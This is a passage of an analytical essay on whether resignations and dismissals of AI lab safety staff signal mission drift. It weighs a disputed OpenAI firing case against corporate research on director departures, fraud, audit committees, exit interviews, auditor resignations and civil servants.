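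A real violation does not rule out retaliation. Safety staff handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders, sometimes under rules that are still changing. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. In those conditions, a company that wanted to get rid of a critic could probably find a broken rule. A dismissed employee might have broken a rule and still have kept their job if they had been less troublesome.

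### What would settle a disputed dismissal

The public statements don't do much to show whether a company fired someone for misconduct or in retaliation, because both sides would say about the same things in either case. The company would cite misconduct and deny retaliating, and most people fired for cause think the firing was unfair.

The reason for a dismissal matters more than the reason for a resignation, because a dismissal is the company's decision, while a resignation shows what one employee thought. If OpenAI did fire people for protecting outside oversight of its models, that would be some of the most direct evidence of drift on this subject. If it fired them for ordinary breaches of confidentiality, their exits aren't evidence of drift and don't belong in a count of protest departures. Until someone can show which it was, the count should list disputed dismissals separately.

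Some of the facts can be checked. Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both have timestamps. METR knows what Korbak sent it. The board members and executives whom Balesni says he consulted could confirm or deny that he did. The text of OpenAI's policies in September would show whether the rules were as clear as the company says, and the date it opened its investigation would show whether the investigation began before or after any objection that annoyed executives.

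The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing. The firings look selective if an engineer on a product team sent similar material to a business partner and got a warning, but look like policy if OpenAI fired that engineer too. Outsiders rarely see such comparisons unless a case goes to court, and companies have legitimate reasons, such as employees' privacy, not to publish personnel files. The three could remove part of that obstacle by asking OpenAI to release its findings about them.

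California's whistleblower law might not help them much, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. This fear is easier to test than their account of past events. Altman had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it becomes harder to believe that it fired Korbak to weaken outside scrutiny, but if METR's access shrinks, his account becomes more likely, whatever OpenAI's investigation found.

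## What resignations have predicted in other professions

Only a few dozen departures of safety staff are well documented, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a lab has drifted from its mission. Departures from corporate boards are easier to study because thousands of directors have left large American companies, and researchers can check whether those companies later corrected their accounts or faced a fraud lawsuit.

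A board of directors oversees a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. Most of the research concerns outside directors, who have no other job at the company and may meet only a dozen times a year. They see things the public doesn't, as safety staff do, but they give up less by leaving and may suffer if they stay too long. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* (Srinivasan, 2005) examined 409 companies that corrected their published earnings. At those that had overstated earnings, director turnover over the next three years was 48%, compared with 33% at companies that had performed similarly. Lawsuits and regulators did the directors little harm, but their prospects for board seats worsened.

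A safety researcher's incentives are close to the reverse of a director's. Leaving can mean giving up a large salary and unvested shares, though a researcher who leaves in protest may gain standing among peers who distrust the labs. Staying carries no obvious penalty. A director might therefore leave on a mild suspicion when a researcher would need a stronger reason, which would make a researcher's exit better evidence than a director's. This doesn't extend to a researcher's exit statement, because criticism is easier to make when it wins admiration.

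### Departures that nobody expected

The largest body of evidence comes from *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015), which followed 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010. It identified departures by comparing the list of directors that each company sent its shareholders one year with the next year's list. This method found 7,154 departures, including those of directors who left without comment.

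Most of these exits meant nothing. Directors aged 70 or over were about three times as likely to leave as younger ones, mainly because many boards have a retirement age. So the researchers tried to isolate the surprising departures, in three ways:

- The simplest measure counted anyone who left before turning 70, which covered 56% of departures.
- A second used a statistical model of each director's age, other jobs, committee seats and attendance. A departure was a surprise if the model had given the director a better than 75% chance of staying another year. About 30% qualified.
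- The third added facts about the company, such as its size and recent performance, so that directors pushed out after a bad year wouldn't count as surprises. About 30% qualified here too.

The table gives the results for the third measure, after adjusting for other differences between companies.

| Event in the following 12 months | Usual rate | Increase after a surprise departure | Relative increase |
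|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts restated because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points | 25.5% |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points | 23.8% |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points | 9.4% |
| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 18.8% | 3.1 points | 16.5% |

Shares in companies with a surprise departure also returned 0.32 to 0.38 percentage points a month less than shares in companies that had lost no independent director, a gap of roughly 4 points over a year. Over two years, operating profits at the companies with surprise departures fell by about 0.7% of assets more than at similar companies.

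When Fahlenbrach and colleagues grouped all the departures together, the exits predicted none of the events in the table, because the expected departures hid the effect of the surprising ones. An earlier version of the research, *The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010), covered 30,421 departures from 1989 to 2004. It did find that a fraud lawsuit was 19% more likely after any outside director left, but the increase was larger after a surprise departure, at 31% to 35%.

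This lesson should transfer to AI labs better than any of the numbers. Comparing OpenAI's losses of AGI safety staff in 2024 with ordinary turnover was a crude way to apply it. A better method would predict each person's chance of leaving from their time at the lab, their vesting dates, any recent tender offer and whether their manager had just quit. A departure a week after a large block of shares vests would then count for little. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, two months before his options vested, would probably count as a surprise.

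The effects are also small. About 78% of companies that unexpectedly lost a director had none of these troubles in the next year. The increases in restatements, lawsuits and the combined measure correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1.3. If a safety researcher's unexpected departure were as informative about mission drift, an observer who put the chance of drift at 30% should raise it to about 35%.

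The true figure for labs could be lower than this, because a typical board has only around nine members, so one exit is a large share of the people who know what is going on, while a big lab may have 200 safety staff. It could also be higher, because safety staff work at the company every day and usually give up more by leaving. Mission drift is also a different outcome from a lawsuit or a falling share price.

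### Whether the exit causes the trouble

A director's surprise departure might predict trouble because the director saw it coming, or because the board got worse without that director. Either explanation could also apply at AI labs, where the departure of safety researchers may itself reduce internal opposition.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues used directors' deaths to test whether losing a director causes trouble or directors leave because they foresee it. Deaths are not a response to expected trouble, so if the loss itself causes trouble, trouble should also become more common after a director dies. After the 124 deaths they found, profits did not fall, and lawsuits and restatements did not increase. There was, however, weak evidence that losing a director made extreme falls in the share price more likely.

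With only 124 deaths, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. But the timing supports the same conclusion. In the earlier version of the research, Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite evidence that the alleged wrongdoing in fraud lawsuits lasted 376 days on average, and that another 100 days passed before anyone sued. So in many cases the director was still on the board during the alleged misconduct.

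Departures from AI labs may still do harm. When one member leaves a board, the others remain, and the law requires the board to exist. OpenAI was free to close its Superalignment team, and did so after both leaders resigned.

The 2010 version also addresses a common reason for ignoring an exit, that the person left for a better job. About 1,500 directors unexpectedly left one board and joined another in the same year, usually at a larger and more stable company. Lawsuits and restatements were still more likely at the companies they had left, so a departure can be informative even when the new post is attractive. The finding is weaker for researchers, though, because a director can join a new board without leaving the old one, while an OpenAI researcher who takes a job at Anthropic has to leave OpenAI, however happy they were there.

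### Leaving during an undiscovered fraud

Yanmin Gao and three colleagues studied whether outside directors left companies during a financial fraud, before anyone had exposed it. *Go Before the Whistle Blows*, Alpha Architect's summary of their study, reports unexpected turnover of 19.49% at these companies, compared with 12.31% at honest companies of similar size in the same industries and years.

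That gap is much larger than the effects in the table above, but it is based on the chance of an exit when there is fraud, and an observer who has seen an exit needs the chance of fraud. Suppose 4% of companies are committing fraud. One unexpected director departure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (19.49 / 12.31), which raises the chance of fraud only to about 6%.

Gao and colleagues could also study only frauds that had been discovered. If a director's departure makes journalists or regulators look harder, frauds that drove directors away were more likely to enter the sample, and the real difference in turnover is smaller than it appears.

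Still, turnover increased with the seriousness of the fraud. Directors were more likely to leave when the company had invented transactions and when it later paid a larger settlement. That pattern is hard to explain if the departures were unrelated to what the directors knew. Desmond Tsang, one of Gao's co-authors, told Jezer-Morton in *Walking Away Rather Than Blowing the Whistle* that directors seemed to walk away instead of fixing the problem, but he added that the researchers hadn't interviewed any of them about their motives.

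Fraud is a poor model for most alleged drift at AI labs because fraud is secret and illegal, and a director who stays may share the blame. Anthropic, for example, announced that it had dropped its pause pledge, so nobody needed to infer the change from a resignation. The comparison with fraud works better for things a lab would rather hide, such as OpenAI's weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

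Directors who owned more shares were more likely to leave the fraudulent companies. This probably doesn't apply to safety researchers at all, because unvested equity gives them a reason to stay.

### Who was in a position to know

Other research suggests that it matters a great deal which director leaves. The members of a board's audit committee oversee the company's accounts, so they should hear about problems first. Jagannathan, Krishnamurthy and Spizman (2021), in *Board committees and director departures*, found that the quality of a company's earnings figures was declining when audit committee members who also sat on other boards left. They found no such pattern for other directors.

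The results also go against the usual account of why directors resign. They are more consistent with directors wanting a quiet life and less risk of being sued than with directors protecting their reputations. A resignation can therefore be good evidence of trouble even if the director didn't resign on principle.

Liu, Huang and Huang (2025), in *More than solely reactive*, compared companies that restated their accounts between 2004 and 2020 with companies that didn't. They divided the history of each misstatement into four periods. Audit committee members at the restating companies were significantly more likely to leave in all four, including the period before the misstatement occurred. Members who left that early couldn't have been reacting to the false accounts. They may have seen that managers were careless or under pressure, or the company may have been an unpleasant place to serve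 for reasons that also made misstatement more likely.

This should apply fairly well to AI labs. David Robinson's departure is better evidence about how OpenAI prepares a launch than Coxon's is about safety testing at Anthropic, because Robinson worked on launch safety reports and Coxon worked on pretraining. This difference is lost in a simple headcount. The early departures in Liu and colleagues' data also suggest that a resignation can be a warning even when the person can't name a broken rule, though outsiders would find it nearly impossible to tell such a warning from ordinary unhappiness.

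### The reasons directors give

Since August 2004, American listed companies have had to report a director's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and disclose whether it involved a disagreement. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) examined 54,404 filings from companies in the S&P 500 stock index and found 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives between 2016 and 2024. Companies attributed only four of them, or 0.1%, to disagreement. The sample covers only companies still in the index, so it leaves out any that collapsed, where disputes were probably more common.

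Some of the silent departures did involve a dispute. Meta disclosed no disagreement in its filing when Peter Thiel left the board, but later reports said he had objected to the company's metaverse plans at the board meeting before he left. Tesla also disclosed no concerns in its filing when Dave Morton resigned as chief accounting officer after less than a month, but later reports said he felt that executives had neglected his worries about Elon Musk's plan to take the company private.

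Directors have several reasons to keep quiet. They may still own shares, other boards may blacklist a troublemaker, and Delaware court decisions have made them worry that resigning in protest could breach their duty to shareholders. The company, which writes the filing, doesn't want its share price to fall.

Keren Bar-Hava and Dan Segal tested whether directors gave their true reasons for leaving, using about 900 departures between 2004 and 2007. They sorted the stated reasons into four categories, including disagreement, according to Fahlenbrach and colleagues. If directors were honest, the risk of a lawsuit should have risen mainly after departures attributed to disagreement, but it rose after departures in every category.

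A later version, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, by Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, found that companies tended to perform badly both before and after a director resigned with a vague reason, an unverifiable one, or none. The published article, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (2021), adds that investors reacted negatively to these resignations but not strongly enough, probably because the reasons sounded harmless.

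A company in trouble holds more meetings, so a director who resigns saying they are too busy may be telling the truth and still be leaving because of the trouble. These results therefore show that readers shouldn't take a vague reason as a sign that all is well, but they don't prove that every vague reason is a lie.

Departing lab staff have much the same reasons to be polite, including shares they still hold and friends they want to keep, and some have signed contracts that restrict what they can say. So this finding probably applies to them too. OpenAI's friendly notice about Dario Amodei's departure in 2020 was much like the filings.

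Regulators can sometimes make a company disclose why a director resigned. In March 2026 the Israeli listed company Max Stock announced the resignation of its director Erez Nahum. Three days later it published his reasons, which included a dispute involving the investment firm Apax, because the Israel Securities Authority took the position that the company had to disclose the circumstances (Max Stock, 2026). Anthropic's directors came under American disclosure rules when its shares began trading in November. Those rules cover only directors and principal officers, so the head of a safety team could still leave without the company having to file anything.

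### Directors who resign in public

The few directors who criticise the company as they leave are the closest match to Jan Leike or Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) compared 52 resignations announced in the press between 1990 and 2003 with 52 randomly chosen cases in which directors left quietly.

Half of the 52 resignation announcements gave reasons such as other work, health or family. Dewally and Peck classed the other half as conflicts. Directors blamed uncooperative managers in 23% of all the announcements, and smaller numbers cited a regulatory investigation or poor performance. Another 13% gave no reason, but Dewally and Peck counted them as conflicts because the share price usually fell after them. Roughly a quarter of the directors in the conflict group had therefore made no criticism.

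Share prices fell by 3.1% on average in the three days around a conflict announcement. They did not change significantly after the other announcements, and in a larger sample they rose slightly. The companies whose directors claimed to be busy also showed no sign of inflating their earnings. This fits poorly with Bar-Hava and colleagues' evidence that harmless reasons conceal trouble. Perhaps directors who tell the press they are busy are mostly telling the truth, unlike those who let the company give a reason in a filing. Dewally and Peck had only 26 such announcements, so the larger study of filings is the better guide to ordinary departures.

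The critics tended to be well placed to judge, since they were more often finance professionals and more often sat on the audit or pay committee. The companies they left had falling profits and weak boards, frequently chaired by the chief executive. Their accounts also showed a rise in accruals (income recorded but not yet received in cash), which can mean that managers are making the results look better than they are. So public critics were generally leaving companies that had real problems.

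The directors who went public also had careers to protect. They were in their mid-fifties, about ten years younger than those who left quietly, and Dewally and Peck think they wanted to distance themselves from a failing company. Their criticism was self-interested but still pointed to real problems, so a critic's motives alone don't show whether the criticism is right. The same applies to criticism from a researcher who joins a rival lab, as Leike did.

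Evidence on how companies fare after such resignations is mixed. Dewally and Peck found that in the six months after a conflict announcement, the company's shares beat the market and it was more likely to change its managers. They conclude that public criticism put pressure on the board, but some companies recover from poor performance without any pressure. Fahlenbrach and colleagues report that Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen studied 181 directors who resigned amid disputes, mostly at small companies, and found that the companies performed worse in the following year and had a higher risk of leaving the stock exchange.

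Even the optimistic result would be hard to apply to AI labs. Shareholders who hear a director's complaint can sell their shares or vote against the managers, but a safety researcher's complaint reaches mostly journalists, colleagues and the public, few of whom have a vote in how the lab is run.

### What people say later

Ordinary employees also change their account of why they left. In *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985), Zarandona and Camuso compared the reasons people gave in exit interviews with the reasons they gave 18 months later. In the exit interviews, 38% cited pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisor. Later, only 12% cited pay and 24% blamed their supervisor.

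The simplest explanation is that people leaving a job still want a good reference, so they cite pay, which offends nobody. Eighteen months later, their old boss's opinion matters less. Memory could also have played a part, since people may come to blame a supervisor for a decision that was mostly about money.

This probably applies to AI labs too, where Steven Adler and Shaya Zarkesh made their most specific criticisms months after leaving. But late statements have a weakness too, because the news, a new employer or new friends may have influenced the person since they left.

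### Auditors

When a company's outside auditor resigns, the public gets an unusually complete account. An American listed company must report the change, say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreement over the accounts in the previous two years. The auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with that description.

Susan Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client had become more likely to be sued, and also when the client no longer suited the audit firm. An auditor's resignation is some evidence of trouble at the client, but auditors choose clients for business reasons, and few people would call their resignations protests.

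*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators detected many of them, while auditors, investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission detected fewer than one might expect. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward made people more likely to speak. Concern for reputation generally had little effect, except on journalists covering large cases.

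That is encouraging for anyone who relies on lab employees, who have inside access. It also casts some doubt on the idea that safety researchers speak out mainly to impress their peers. However, people who report fraud at an ordinary company have no equivalent of the AI safety community, where a well-argued resignation can make someone famous.

The auditors' letter would be easy to adapt to AI labs. If a lab had to state why a head of safety had left, and that person could publicly agree or disagree, outsiders would learn much more than they do from a farewell post. No such rule applied when OpenAI fired three safety staff in October 2026, so neither side had to answer the other's specific claims.

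### Civil servants after a change of government

None of these professions is built around a mission. Government employees are a closer match, since an election can change their agency's mission while they work there. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, combined US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to see what happened to people whose party had lost the presidency.

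Political appointees left in large numbers after a change of president, but turnover among career civil servants showed no political cycle. However, procurement officers oversaw contracts with larger cost overruns and longer delays when the president belonged to the other party, and the economists' evidence suggests that low morale was the cause. They compared each officer's performance under different presidents, so the result isn't just a difference between Democratic and Republican officers.

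If lab staff behave the same way, a company could change its purpose without losing many people, and the damage would appear in the quality of their work rather than in retention rates. However, mission drift at a lab should cause more departures than a change of president does. A civil servant who dislikes the president can wait for the next election, but a safety researcher who thinks their lab has given up its mission has no such date to wait for and can usually find another well-paid job within weeks.
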